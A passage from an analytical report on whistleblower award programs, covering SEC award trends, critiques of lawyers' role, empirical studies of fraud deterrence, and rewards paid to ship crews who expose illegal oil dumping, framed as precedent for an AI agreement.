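| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large cases strongly affect these totals. The largest award, $279 million in May 2023, made up nearly half of that year's total. The next largest were $114 million in October 2020 and $110 million in September 2021. In August 2024 two whistleblowers shared $98 million, with one of them receiving $82 million. The fall from 2023 to 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how the SEC treats an ordinary whistleblower. The fall in 2025 is more striking, because the SEC made one more award than the year before but paid less than a quarter as much.

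Wang reported in August 2026 that the average award had reached a historic low. By then the SEC had awarded $88 million to 27 people in the fiscal year. Three of them had received nearly 90% of the money, and fourteen had received less than $500,000. One of the three received more than $50 million in April for early information about a company that misled investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

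But the average award was over $3 million, well above the $1.3 million of 2025. Only the median, the middle award when ranked by size, was low. Wang gives no medians for earlier years, so the claim of a historic low is unsupported. The figures do show that most whistleblowers who win an award get far less than the headlines suggest.

The drop in 2025 did not come from a lack of money. The SEC paid out $170 million in cash that fiscal year, mostly on awards it had granted earlier, and the fund still held about $319 million at the end.

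Future awards depend on the sanctions the SEC imposes now, and those look modest. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, but $235 million of that counts as already satisfied through a separate case. If the remaining $860 million had all come from whistleblower cases and the SEC collected all of it, awards at 30% would total about $260 million. The real figure will be much lower, since many cases start without a whistleblower. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the sums ordered are not the best measure of enforcement, but they do limit what whistleblowers can earn.

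### Denials and delays

Between April 21 and July 15, 2025, the SEC denied awards to at least 55 applicants in 31 consecutive decisions. Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025) says reporters at Bloomberg Law found the pattern and asked the SEC about it. Two days later, the agency granted three awards worth about $9 million.

In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, from October to December 2025, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, this was only the second time since 2016 that the agency had granted no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year. A government shutdown closed the agency for about half of the quarter, which may have delayed some awards.

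Advocates for whistleblowers think the SEC is reluctant to pay. They argue that refusing awards saves taxpayers nothing, because violators finance them. That is not quite right, because the law stops replenishing the fund while it holds more than $300 million, and the money that would have gone into it goes to the Treasury instead. But refusing awards does not protect the SEC's own budget.

The more innocent explanation is a backlog. Anyone can apply for an award in any case that the SEC posts, even if their tip had nothing to do with it. In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people and dealt with many weak claims through a shortened procedure. It also made 82 preliminary decisions in favour of an award. Sean McKessy, the first head of the whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, took these as grounds for "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower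 Program Annual Report for FY 2025*.

Awards rebounded from 48 to 65 in 2026, which supports McKessy, because they would not have risen if the SEC had decided to stop paying. Smoak also sees continued support for the program inside the agency but thinks the SEC has become stingier. Outsiders cannot check this because the SEC does not publish the percentages it awards. The same total could come from awards of 30% in smaller cases or 15% in larger ones.

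Even a successful applicant often waits years without hearing anything. If the insider in the earlier example receives the $2.3 million six years after reporting, the award is worth about $1.7 million on the day of the report, at a discount rate of 5% a year. The uncertainty may be worse than the wait. Financial Advisor reports a suggestion to let enforcement staff tell whistleblowers more about the progress of their cases, which would cost the SEC very little.

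The office that handles the claims is small, with eight lawyers in 2012 and 13 in 2021, plus three on loan from elsewhere in the agency. The SEC as a whole lost 17% of its staff in 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026).

The number of tips the SEC receives each year more than doubled, from 12,300 in fiscal 2022 to about 27,000 in 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. The same two sent over 14,000 in 2024 and about 7,000 in 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* They account for most of the growth since 2022, though tips from everyone else also rose by over a third in 2025, to about 15,000, after staying at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

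The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous claims for an award, and in 2025 it barred five people. This power is aimed at award claims, which come at the end of the process, so it does little about someone who sends thousands of tips and never applies for money. City Journal proposes penalties for frivolous tips, like those that courts impose on lawyers who file frivolous lawsuits. Such penalties would also frighten honest insiders who are unsure whether what they saw was illegal. Since two people cause the problem, a limit on the number of tips from one person seems a better answer.

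### The role of private lawyers

The program's best-known critic is Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas. Platt used freedom of information requests to find out who had won awards up to 2020 and which lawyers had represented them. His requests covered both the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which runs a similar program for derivatives markets.

Platt thinks the two agencies have too few staff to sort the tips and have in effect left the sorting to private lawyers, who decide which whistleblowers to represent. The University of Kansas's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022) reports that the SEC received nearly 50 tips per working day in 2021 and had a few dozen people to read them.

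Platt reports in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that whistleblowers with a lawyer won twice as many SEC awards as those without, and five times as much money. Platt also found that one law firm's clients received a fifth of all the money the SEC awarded. About a quarter went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC, which could mean up to $70 million in fees for the agency's former staff. At the CFTC, a single firm's clients received two-thirds of the money.

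Lawyers typically charge 30 to 40% of the award plus costs. Platt estimated in 2022 that lawyers and other intermediaries had taken nearly a third of the money in the two programs, and in 2023 that they took up to a quarter of the SEC's. The SEC's totals therefore overstate what whistleblowers receive, and the fees weaken the incentive Congress meant to create. Platt calculates that the money spent on these fees could have roughly quadrupled the SEC's tip-sorting staff.

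Platt also suspects favouritism. In 2022 the SEC awarded $14 million to Carson Block, a short seller (an investor who profits when a company's shares fall). The agency's staff had said he did not qualify. Block's lawyer was a former SEC official whose clients had won more than any other lawyer's.

Schweller and Schepis (2022), in *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program*, use the same documents to defend the program. They count 64 law firms with successful clients, of which only 12 had employed former SEC staff, and 54 people who won awards without a lawyer. They found no document showing favouritism. They are not neutral either, because they write for Whistleblower Network News, whose lawyer in the records request makes a living representing whistleblowers.

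The two sets of figures are compatible because Platt counts money and the defenders count firms. Firms with former SEC staff made up just under a fifth of the successful firms. If Platt's figure of a quarter refers to the same firms, they won about 30% of the money that went to whistleblowers with lawyers. That is more than their share of the successful firms, but far from a monopoly. One client's award can also distort such figures. The $114 million award of October 2020 was about a sixth of everything the SEC had awarded up to then.

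A higher success rate does not prove favouritism. Experienced lawyers can choose the strongest cases, as the Justice Department does under the False Claims Act, and former SEC staff know what an investigator needs to see. Testing for favouritism would require comparing equally good tips from different lawyers, including tips that failed, and the SEC does not publish the information needed to do this. The Block award is harder to explain without favouritism, but it is only one case.

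Whistleblowers received almost $600 million in total in 2023. City Journal goes further than Platt and claims that well-connected insiders took that entire amount. Platt calls the programs "good programs that could be, and should be, better" and does not want to abolish them.

Platt's complaint about secrecy is the strongest part of the critique. Congress told the SEC not to release anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, and the SEC withholds a great deal on that basis. When it announces an award, it does not name the company or the type of violation. In its fiscal 2022 report, it also dropped statistics it had published for years, including the share of awards that went to insiders, the share of tips that started a new investigation and the number of lawyers in the whistleblower office. The 2025 report still omits them.

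The SEC last published figures on award recipients for 2021. About 60% were current or former insiders, and 56% had provided information that led staff to open a new investigation or examination. The others had helped with existing ones. Such figures seem unlikely to identify anyone, and they matter for judging the program because an award to a short seller who has already profited from a falling share price does not bring forward an insider who would otherwise have kept quiet.

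Secrecy also affects an insider's decision about whether to report. Judging by the yearly numbers of tips and awards, fewer than one tip in a hundred earns an award. A well-documented tip from an employee must have much better odds, but the SEC publishes nothing that the employee could use to estimate them. In August 2022, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda urged the agency to consider disclosing more about how it decides on claims and awards.

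*Uncovering Private Lawyers' Role in Whistleblower Programs*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Platt's proposed reforms. They include publishing what successful tips have in common, so that people without well-connected lawyers can prepare better tips. Platt would also set rules for contacts between whistleblowers' lawyers and enforcement staff, make lawyers disclose their fees and cap those fees.

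Publishing more about successful tips would cost little and should help everyone except the lawyers who now sell that knowledge. A cap on lawyers' fees is riskier, because lawyers already turn down small cases and would turn down more if their share were lower. Insiders in those cases would have to file without help, and they could not stay anonymous, because the SEC accepts anonymous claims only through a lawyer.

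## Did the SEC program reduce fraud? The studies

The SEC program took effect in August 2011 for every company listed in the United States, so researchers lacked the usual comparison group of similar companies that the law did not cover. Comparing fraud before and after 2011 is unreliable, because the Dodd-Frank Act changed much else in financial regulation and companies were still recovering from the financial crisis. Researchers also had to find a way to measure undiscovered fraud.

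### A comparison group from state pension funds

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, looked for companies that the program affected less. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. State pension funds own shares in many companies, so a company that deceives its shareholders may also be defrauding a state. Someone who exposes the fraud can then claim a share of what the state recovers. Even a company in Ohio, which had no such law, faces this risk if a California state pension fund owns its shares.

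Berger and Lee checked which companies had such a fund among their shareholders between 2008 and 2010. Those companies already had reason to fear a paid whistleblower, so the SEC program only added to the threat, while for all other companies the threat was new. If awards deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more among the newly exposed companies. Comparing the two groups should cancel out any change that affected all companies equally.

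Suppose a measure of fraud risk starts at 1.00 in both groups. After 2011 it falls to 0.95 among the companies already exposed and to 0.80 among the newly exposed. The crisis, the rest of the Act and other shared influences account for a fall of 0.05 in both groups. The remaining fall of 0.15 among the newly exposed companies is the estimated effect of the program.

Berger and Lee use this method to estimate that the program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22%, depending on the statistical model. The study covers more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches.

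The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because companies that already faced state whistleblowers may also have responded to the SEC program, and the method subtracts their response. It could also be smaller, because the estimate may include differences in how small and large companies recovered from the crisis. State funds hold shares in most large companies, so the newly exposed companies were presumably smaller on average.

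### A score in place of fraud

Berger and Lee used the F-score, a formula that uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is to be misstating them. They could not rely on a count of the frauds that the authorities caught, because a successful program deters some frauds and exposes more of the rest.

*Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (Lee, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that introduced the method, explains how the score works. The score's inventors compared the accounts of companies that the SEC had pursued for misstatements between 1982 and 2005 with those of other companies. Several features were more common in the misstated accounts. For example, customers owed the company unusually large sums, which can mean that it had booked sales too early or invented them. Inventory had grown, and more of the assets were "soft", meaning neither cash nor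 property and equipment. The formula turns these features into a probability of misstatement and divides it by the average for all companies, so a score of 2 means twice the average risk.

The score correctly identifies about 70% of misstating companies, but it is of little use for judging a single company because misstatements are so rare in the data. The SEC had caught them in only 0.37% of the annual accounts. If the score also wrongly flagged 30% of honest companies, then out of 10,000 companies it would flag 26 of the 37 that were misstating their accounts and almost 3,000 that were not. Comparing averages across two large groups is more informative, as long as the errors affect both groups equally.

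The score can still mislead because it is based on frauds that the SEC caught, so it may miss the kinds that escape the SEC. It also rises when managers stretch the accounting rules without breaking them, or when a company is growing fast. Lee found no sign that exposed companies went on to grow more slowly. About 80% of the fall in the score came from soft assets and money owed by customers, where misreporting is most likely to show. These findings make it more plausible that the fall reflects more honest reporting.

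The number of frauds the program prevented is harder to estimate. The midpoint of Berger and Lee's range is 17%. Applying that to the 0.37% of accounts in which the SEC caught a misstatement implies about 6 fewer misstatements for every 10,000 annual accounts. Berger and Lee instead apply it to an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud, which implies that the program keeps 1.9% of companies, or 190 in 10,000, from committing fraud. By the same calculation, the program saves 0.29% of the companies' market value a year. The last two estimates assume that the program reduces hidden fraud by the same proportion as the fraud the SEC catches, which Berger and Lee cannot check.

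### How the estimates changed

Lee's dissertation put the effect of the SEC program at about 7%, less than half the midpoint of the later range. Its sample was smaller, with 223 newly exposed companies and 882 already exposed, which may explain part of the difference.

Lee also tested the state laws directly, using 3,164 companies between 2001 and 2010. A company became exposed when a fund from a state with a suitable law bought its shares, or when a state whose fund already held its shares passed such a law. The predicted likelihood of fraud then fell by 7%, though this took two to three years to appear. Spagnolo and Nyreröd cite a 2019 draft in which Berger and Lee estimated the effect of the state laws at 5 to 9%. Berger and Lee's final estimate was 11.5%.

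To check that pension funds were not just choosing safer companies, Lee looked at states whose laws cover only fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Lee's sample excluded health care companies, so these laws should not have affected accounting fraud in it. In the test of the state laws, the estimated effect was about half as large as the main one and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the test used only 372 companies, too few to rule out a real effect. The equivalent check on the SEC program used 882 companies and was more convincing, because the estimate was slightly positive and clearly different from the main result.

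Lee also found that the size of the state funds' holding made no difference, which is puzzling because executives should be more aware of the risk when the funds own a large part of the company. Lee concludes that exposure to the law matters more than the size of the stake. But few executives can have worried about a state false claims suit just because a distant pension fund had bought a few of their shares. Lawyers may have warned them of the risk, or the funds may have affected companies in some other way.

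The audit fee results changed too. Lee had found that auditors charged exposed companies 4 to 5% less, which would make sense if auditors saw less risk of fraud. The published study found that the SEC program had no effect on audit fees. This removes some supporting evidence that did not depend on the score, but the main result could still be right, since auditors might also charge more for a client that whistleblowers could report.

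### Aggressive accounting

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu measured accruals, the income and expenses that a company records before any money changes hands. Managers who want to make their results look better often do it through accruals, because these depend on judgment. Wiedman and Zhu estimated a normal level of accruals for each company from its cash flows, revenue and equipment, and treated the rest as abnormal, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*. In a sample running from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals were about 11% lower after the program began than before. Scores from a second formula, used to predict fraud, also fell.

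The before-and-after comparison has the weakness described above, so Wiedman and Zhu added three checks. Abnormal accruals fell more at American companies than at Canadian ones. They did not fall significantly at health care companies, whose employees could already earn awards under the False Claims Act. Among 224 companies whose internal reporting systems had been rated just before the program began, abnormal accruals fell most at those with poor systems.

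The Canadian comparison removes the effect of anything that happened in both countries, but it cannot separate the program's effect from that of the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act. The health care comparison can do this only imperfectly, because most misleading accounts deceive shareholders rather than the government. The third check is the most persuasive. If the program works through fear of whistleblowers, it should most affect companies that don't listen to employees' concerns, because their employees have more reason to go to the SEC.

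Companies also reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls after 2011. Wiedman and Zhu interpret this as real improvement. Some of it may be, but companies that feared scrutiny could also have become less willing to report weaknesses.

### Insider trading

Executives commit insider trading when they buy or sell shares using important information that the public does not have. Falsifying accounts usually takes several people and leaves documents behind, whereas an executive can make an illegal trade alone. A reward program should therefore have less effect on insider trading than on accounting fraud.

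The SEC had offered rewards for reporting insider trading since 1989. It made only five awards in 20 years, the largest for $55,220, and many of its staff did not know the rewards existed. For insider trading, the 2011 program replaced this scheme with large, well-publicised rewards.

*The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2024) tests whether executives responded to the SEC program. An executive who buys shares just before good news makes an unusually large profit, so falling profits suggest that executives are using less private information. A 2020 CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title describes an earlier version of the paper, which covers 19,999 purchases by top executives between 2007 and 2014.

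Raleigh identified the companies the program threatened most in three ways: whether they had lobbied against it, whether they had weak internal reporting systems, and whether their share price rose around the time the law passed, a possible sign that investors expected them to benefit from more scrutiny. All three gave similar results. At the companies that had lobbied, executives' profits on purchases fell by 0.05 to 0.10% a day relative to other companies. Over a month of 21 trading days, that would be roughly 1 to 2%. Executives also became less likely to sell before bad news.

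A company may have lobbied because of its size or its exposure to other parts of the Act. This is less of a concern because three different measures agree, but the measures may overlap, since companies that lobbied also tended to have weak reporting systems. The study also measures profitable trading, not all of which is illegal.

Whistleblowers rarely seem to expose insider trading. Only 5% of tips in 2020 were about it. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, examined about 3,149 SEC cases from 2011 to 2025 that were large enough to qualify for an award. Insider trading accounted for about 1.2% of the $55.8 billion in sanctions in those cases. If Raleigh is right, executives reacted to a risk that seldom materialised. That is possible, because people can be deterred by a risk they overestimate, but their fear may fade as they learn how small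 the risk is.

### Companies that moved their accountants

Some companies seem to have responded by keeping information away from potential whistleblowers. Lin, Song and Wang (2025), in *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, studied foreign companies with American operations between 2005 and 2015. Only those registered with the SEC came under the program. After 2011, the registered companies cut their number of accountants in the United States by 7% relative to the others. Their sales and number of other employees there did not change significantly.

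The companies did this by hiring fewer accountants, and they tried harder to keep the ones they had, particularly senior staff. This is consistent with a fear of whistleblowers, because a dismissed accountant leaves with knowledge of the company and a grievance against it. The reduction was larger at companies with more exposure to corruption and at those from countries that cooperate less with American regulators.

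Registered companies' accounts also became less reliable, judging by the F-score and abnormal accruals. American companies' accounts appeared to improve on the same kinds of measure. Lin and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that a multinational can move accounting work abroad, while an American company must keep most of its accountants at home. They call the evidence on reporting quality suggestive, and other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act may also have affected registered companies. But the pattern resembles the prediction of Zheng and Nan's model that managers who fear a large award will share less information with their staff.

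### What whistleblowers add to an investigation

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) examine whether whistleblowers help the authorities once a case exists, in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*. They obtained 934 complaints from employees saying their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. The employees had filed them with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency, which handles such complaints and passes them to the SEC. The researchers then matched the complaints to cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice had brought over false accounts.

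*Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (ASU News, 2017) reports that penalties were much higher when a whistleblower was involved. A 2014 draft found even larger differences, according to American University's *Benefits of Whistleblower Programs Outweigh Costs*.

| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower | Gap | Gap in the 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million | $21.8 million | $92.9 million |
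| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million | $46.6 million | $56.5 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months | 19.4 months | about 27 months |

The gap in company penalties shrank by three quarters between the two versions. A few very large penalties can change such estimates a lot, so the researchers advise caution.

The finding on case length also changed. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary publisher, cases with whistleblowers took nearly ten months longer in the draft, and the researchers suggested that whistleblowers gave investigators more to look into. The published article emphasises that regulators begin proceedings sooner when a whistleblower is involved. Both could be true if regulators bring charges earlier but then have more to prove.

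None of this measures the effect of paying whistleblowers. The complaints were made from 2002 to 2010, before the SEC program began, under a law that protected whistleblowers but offered no award. Call and colleagues state that they did not set out to evaluate any program. Large frauds also have more witnesses and attract heavier penalties, so long prison sentences could be more common in cases with whistleblowers even if the whistleblowers contributed nothing. The researchers could not tell whether investigators had used the employees' information.

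In 135 of the 148 whistleblower cases, the employee filed the complaint after the authorities had started to investigate. If these employees helped, they did so mainly by explaining a fraud that investigators had already found. The SEC pays for this kind of help as well as for new leads, but a program meant only to uncover unknown violations would gain less from it.

Spagnolo and Nyreröd roughly estimated whether the tips are worth their cost. By 2018 the SEC had obtained about $60,500 in sanctions for each tip it received, and they put the whistleblower office's salaries at no more than about $2,300 per tip. They argue that the program would cover its administrative costs even if the SEC would have recovered 90% of the money anyway. Their estimate leaves out the awards and the cost of the staff who investigate the cases. Awards take at least 10% of the money collected, so in that pessimistic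 case they would use up the whole gain, and the program would be worth its cost only if it deterred enough fraud.

### Ponzi schemes

Madoff's Ponzi scheme was a main reason for the program, so one might expect a clear effect on such schemes. Austin, in *What Effect Has the SEC’s Whistleblower Award Program had on Ponzi Schemes*, collected every Ponzi scheme that the SEC acted against in the seven years before August 2011 and the ten years after. If awards brought in earlier tips, the SEC should have closed schemes sooner, with fewer victims.

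The SEC acted against an average of 35 schemes a year before the program and 34 a year afterwards. Schemes did not close any sooner, and the total they raised each year did not clearly change. But the median number of victims and the median amount raised per scheme both fell after 2011.

The averages before and after the program began are similar only if the earlier one includes the two years from August 2008, during the financial crisis. The SEC acted against 115 schemes in those two years, probably because investors asked for their money back and the organisers could not pay. Without those years, the earlier average is about 26 a year, and the number of cases rose by roughly 30% after the program began.

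Even a reliable count of cases would be ambiguous. Awards could have deterred some fraud while exposing more of the rest, leaving the count unchanged, or the SEC may have had only enough staff for about 34 cases a year. The average length of the schemes is also ambiguous, because awards might help expose old schemes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would raise the average.

One advantage of studying Ponzi schemes is that they eventually run out of new investors, so most should come to light with or without a whistleblower. If the program strongly deterred them, the number of cases should therefore have fallen over ten years. The lack of a decline is weak evidence that the program did little to discourage people from starting such schemes. This would not be surprising, since a collapsed scheme often has little money left to pay an award.

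The fall in size is also hard to attribute to the program. If early tips had kept schemes small, the schemes should have been shorter too. Austin suggests that publicity about Madoff may have made investors more careful. The SEC may also have started to pursue smaller cases. A 2015 study by Caroline Dayton, which Austin cites, found that after the program began, the SEC brought more cases of the kinds whistleblowers are likely to know about, and that the median penalty in those cases fell.

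Jochnowitz and colleagues worry that the program steers the SEC towards offences that leave a paper trail inside a company. About 60% of the sanctions in their data came from cases involving faulty records. Market manipulation, which investigators detect by comparing trades across markets, accounted for a much smaller share. But their data begin in 2011, so they cannot show that the balance changed. The SEC also found many of the record-keeping cases through routine examinations. These include 84 cases over employees' use of private messaging apps, with about $5.8 billion in sanctions.

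### Payment, protection and the size of the award

Good evidence that does not depend on the SEC program shows that insiders give investigators usable information. It is also reasonable to believe that the program deterred some misreporting by American companies in its first years, because studies with different comparison groups suggest it did. But these studies cover much the same years and infer fraud from similar features of company accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

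Those years ended in 2014, when the SEC had made few awards, so companies must have been responding mostly to what they expected the program to do. The studies cannot show whether deterrence survived the denials and low payments of 2025. Troutman Pepper Locke warned that year that a continued fall in awards could discourage whistleblowers, a plausible but unconfirmed prediction. The number of tips rose in 2025, but the best-informed insiders may still have stopped sending them. A fall in deterrence would take longer to appear in company accounts, judging by the two to three years that companies took to respond to the state laws.

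The studies also don't separate the effect of payment from that of protection. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced large awards, stronger protection from retaliation and anonymous reporting together, so the estimates measure their combined effect. The best evidence that money matters is Berger and Lee's finding that the state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers stronger financial incentives. But states that pay more may also enforce their laws more vigorously.

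Reports by unpaid whistleblowers before 2011 show that reporting can have an effect without awards. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe a 2017 study by Jaron Wilde, one of Call's co-authors, of companies whose employees had complained of retaliation. These companies had fewer accounting irregularities for at least two years afterwards, compared with similar companies. Some would probably have improved anyway, since employees tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst. None of these studies shows how many more people come forward because of an award.

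There is even less evidence about which award percentage works best. Every listed company has faced the same range of 10 to 30% since 2011, so researchers have had no higher or lower rate to compare it with. Laboratory experiments can vary the award, but their participants do not risk their careers. The SEC's 2020 presumption in favour of 30% for smaller awards introduced some variation, which researchers could study if the SEC published the percentages it pays.

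## Ship crews paid for reporting illegal dumping at sea

The SEC program and the False Claims Act enforce American law, mostly against companies that operate in America. American courts also pay foreign sailors who expose breaches of a pollution treaty, and those breaches often happen far outside American waters. These awards are therefore the closest existing precedent for rewards under an AI agreement.

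According to the National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?*, the wreck of the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 released nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil and fouled 120 miles of the Cornish coast. Governments responded with the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) in 1973 and modified it in 1978. The treaty covers oil, chemicals, packaged goods, sewage, garbage and air pollution.

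Most American cases concern oil. Water collects in the bottom of a ship and mixes with oil from the engines. Before pumping this bilge water overboard, the crew must run it through a separator that removes the oil. They can burn the leftover sludge in an incinerator. They must log every transfer and discharge in the ship's Oil Record Book.

### Why inspectors miss the dumping

Disposing of oily water ashore can be very expensive, but pumping it into the sea is free, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Investigates Possible "Magic Pipe" Case on MSC Poesia*. Some crews bypass the ship's oily water separator with a "magic pipe", a detachable pipe or hose that they hide before the ship reaches port. Others run fresh water past the separator's oil sensor, so it detects clean water while oily water goes overboard.

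Illegal dumping usually happens at night in the open ocean. An inspector who boards in port will find a normal engine room and a tidy record book, and only the engine crew will know about the dumping.

The United States applies MARPOL through the 1980 Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. The section of the US Code headed *Penalties for violations* (2018) makes a knowing violation a felony and lets the court give up to half of the fine to "the person giving information leading to conviction".

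American prosecutors have no jurisdiction over a foreign ship that dumps oil on the high seas. But if the ship then enters an American port with an Oil Record Book that leaves out the dumping, the false record is a crime committed in the United States. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Justice Department lawyers say these prosecutions are based on the lying.

### The *Aquarosa* case

Salvador Lopez, a Filipino engineer, joined the new cargo ship *Aquarosa* at a Chinese shipyard in June 2010. He earned about $27,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the chief engineer's salary. On the ship's voyages, he saw senior engineers dumping waste through a "magic pipe" and photographed it with his phone.

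The *Aquarosa* reached Baltimore in February 2011. It was the ship's first American visit, so the Coast Guard sent inspectors aboard, and Lopez handed them a note saying he had something secret to report. According to the US government's *Motion for Whistleblower Award* (2012), he gave them about 300 photographs and a copy of the sounding log, which records how much liquid is in each tank. If a bilge tank empties overnight and the Oil Record Book shows no discharge, the book is false. Lopez had also hidden documents on board so that nobody could destroy them.

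The Coast Guard seized the pipe and questioned the rest of the crew. Several confirmed the story, but others did not, including one who had been told to lie. The photographs and logs made denial pointless. The ship's Danish owner and its Greece-based operator both pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, making false statements and keeping false oil and garbage records. Each paid $925,000 in fines and $275,000 to a conservation fund, and the chief engineer went to prison for three months.

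The fines came to $1.85 million, so Lopez could receive at most $925,000, and the government asked the court to award the full amount. The owner did not object to its half, and Judge Marvin Garbis (2012) granted Lopez $462,500 in April 2012. The operator objected, and the judge did not settle its half until the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Bench Decision Re: Whistleblower Award* (2016), which brought the total to $550,000.

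Garbis thought the award was large enough to encourage other sailors and saw nothing extraordinary in Lopez's situation. An individual had received more in only two of the 70 award cases since 1993. The award was about 20 times Lopez's annual pay, though he received the last of it five years after he handed over the note.

Lopez's lawyer claimed 20% of the award, or $110,000. Garbis refused to enforce the fee agreement because Lopez had given the government his evidence before he hired the lawyer. In an earlier case, an appeals court had reasoned that a large fee weakens the incentive Congress meant to create. Whistleblowers who report to the SEC have no such protection from their lawyers' fees.

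### How many cases begin with the crew

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reviewed the court records of 100 prosecutions from 1993 to 2017. The firm credited whistleblowers with 76% of the successful cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018). The courts awarded 206 people more than $33 million, out of over $270 million in sanctions.

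The firm has an interest in a high figure, but by 2012 the Justice Department was itself attributing over half of its prosecutions to whistleblowers. Its officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that most cases start with tips from people seeking rewards (*Combating Wildlife Trafficking*, 2018).

Some of these sailors might have reported without an award. The crew of the *Iorana* passed an inspector a note about protecting the environment and marine life. But Lopez asked about the award in his first interview.

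The National Whistleblower Center puts the average award at 28.8% of the money collected, but $33 million is about 12% of $270 million. Both figures can be right if the first is an average across cases, because some of the largest penalties led to awards that were a small share of the total. In 2017 a judge ordered Princess Cruises to pay $40 million, the biggest penalty, and awarded $1 million to an engineer who had first gone to the British authorities, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, gives the sums for the first three cases below.

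| Ship or company | Total penalty | Paid to crew | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas Shipholding | $37 million | $5.25 million to 12 people | 14% |
| *Theotokos* | $2.8 million | $540,000 to nine people | 19% |
| *Iorana* | $4 million | $500,000 to four people | 12.5% |
| *Aquarosa* | $2.4 million | $550,000 to one person | 23% |
| Princess Cruises | $40 million | $1 million to one person | 2.5% |
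| *Diamond Queen* | $1.5 million | $375,000 to one person | 25% |

The shares are well below half partly because the award can come only from fines under this Act, not from fines for obstruction or payments to conservation funds. In the *Iorana* case, only $1 million of the $4 million fell under the Act, so even though the four crew members received the maximum award, it was well below half of the total. Prosecutors and the company can agree in a plea deal on how much of the payment falls under the Act, without involving the whistleblower. Another reason is that judges can award less than the maximum, as they did in the *Aquarosa* and *Diamond Queen* cases.

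The Act also sets no minimum award and gives judges no criteria for deciding the amount, so a sailor who has heard that the reward is "half the fine" may expect far too much. However, judges have usually granted whatever the government requested.

### Why it works

Few countries prosecute deliberate dumping, but the Act works largely because an owner who wants American trade must send the ship, its crew and its record book to ports where the Coast Guard can inspect all three. The government can also hold the ship. The *Aquarosa*'s owner and operator had to post a bond and agree to pay for the witnesses' wages and housing before the ship could leave. Holding the ship makes it less likely that the violator will be unable to pay, which can happen in SEC cases.

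The record book makes the case easier to prove, because prosecutors only have to show that the book is false, not where in the Atlantic the crew dumped its oil. An engineer can store the evidence on a phone, and investigators can check it against the pipes, the tank levels and what the other engineers say.

An award also replaces more years of pay when wages are low. The average payment in the 100 cases was about $160,000 per person, or six years of Lopez's pay, which would not make up for losing a whole career. A sailor on Lopez's wage who expected to lose ten years' pay, or $270,000, would need a 49% chance of an award as large as Lopez's to break even. The average award would not cover that loss even if the sailor were certain to receive it.

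Lopez told the court that he had found no work at sea or in the Philippines since reporting, and the judge accepted that virtually every whistleblower under the Act suffers some damage to their career. Protection from retaliation is little help to many sailors because, as *Maritime Whistleblowers* (Kohn, 2019) argues, they live in countries that cannot protect their jobs. Stephen Kohn, a partner in the firm that did the count, concludes that awards are the only practical way to protect these sailors.

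### The objections

Shipowners complain most that crew members delay reporting. *Whistleblower Awards*, a 2012 article by two partners at the law firm Blank Rome, describes crew members who gather photographs for months and wait until the ship reaches an American port while the dumping continues. International safety rules require shipping companies to name someone ashore whom the crew can contact. Over eight months, the *Aquarosa* had called at 16 ports and company superintendents had visited it four times, but Lopez had not told any of them about the dumping.

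Prosecutors answered that a junior engineer had no reason to think the company would side with him against its senior officers. The chief engineer, who was tampering with witnesses at the time, was in the room when the company's lawyers first interviewed Lopez. Prosecutors also knew of sailors who had reported to managers ashore and been ignored or given worse conditions.

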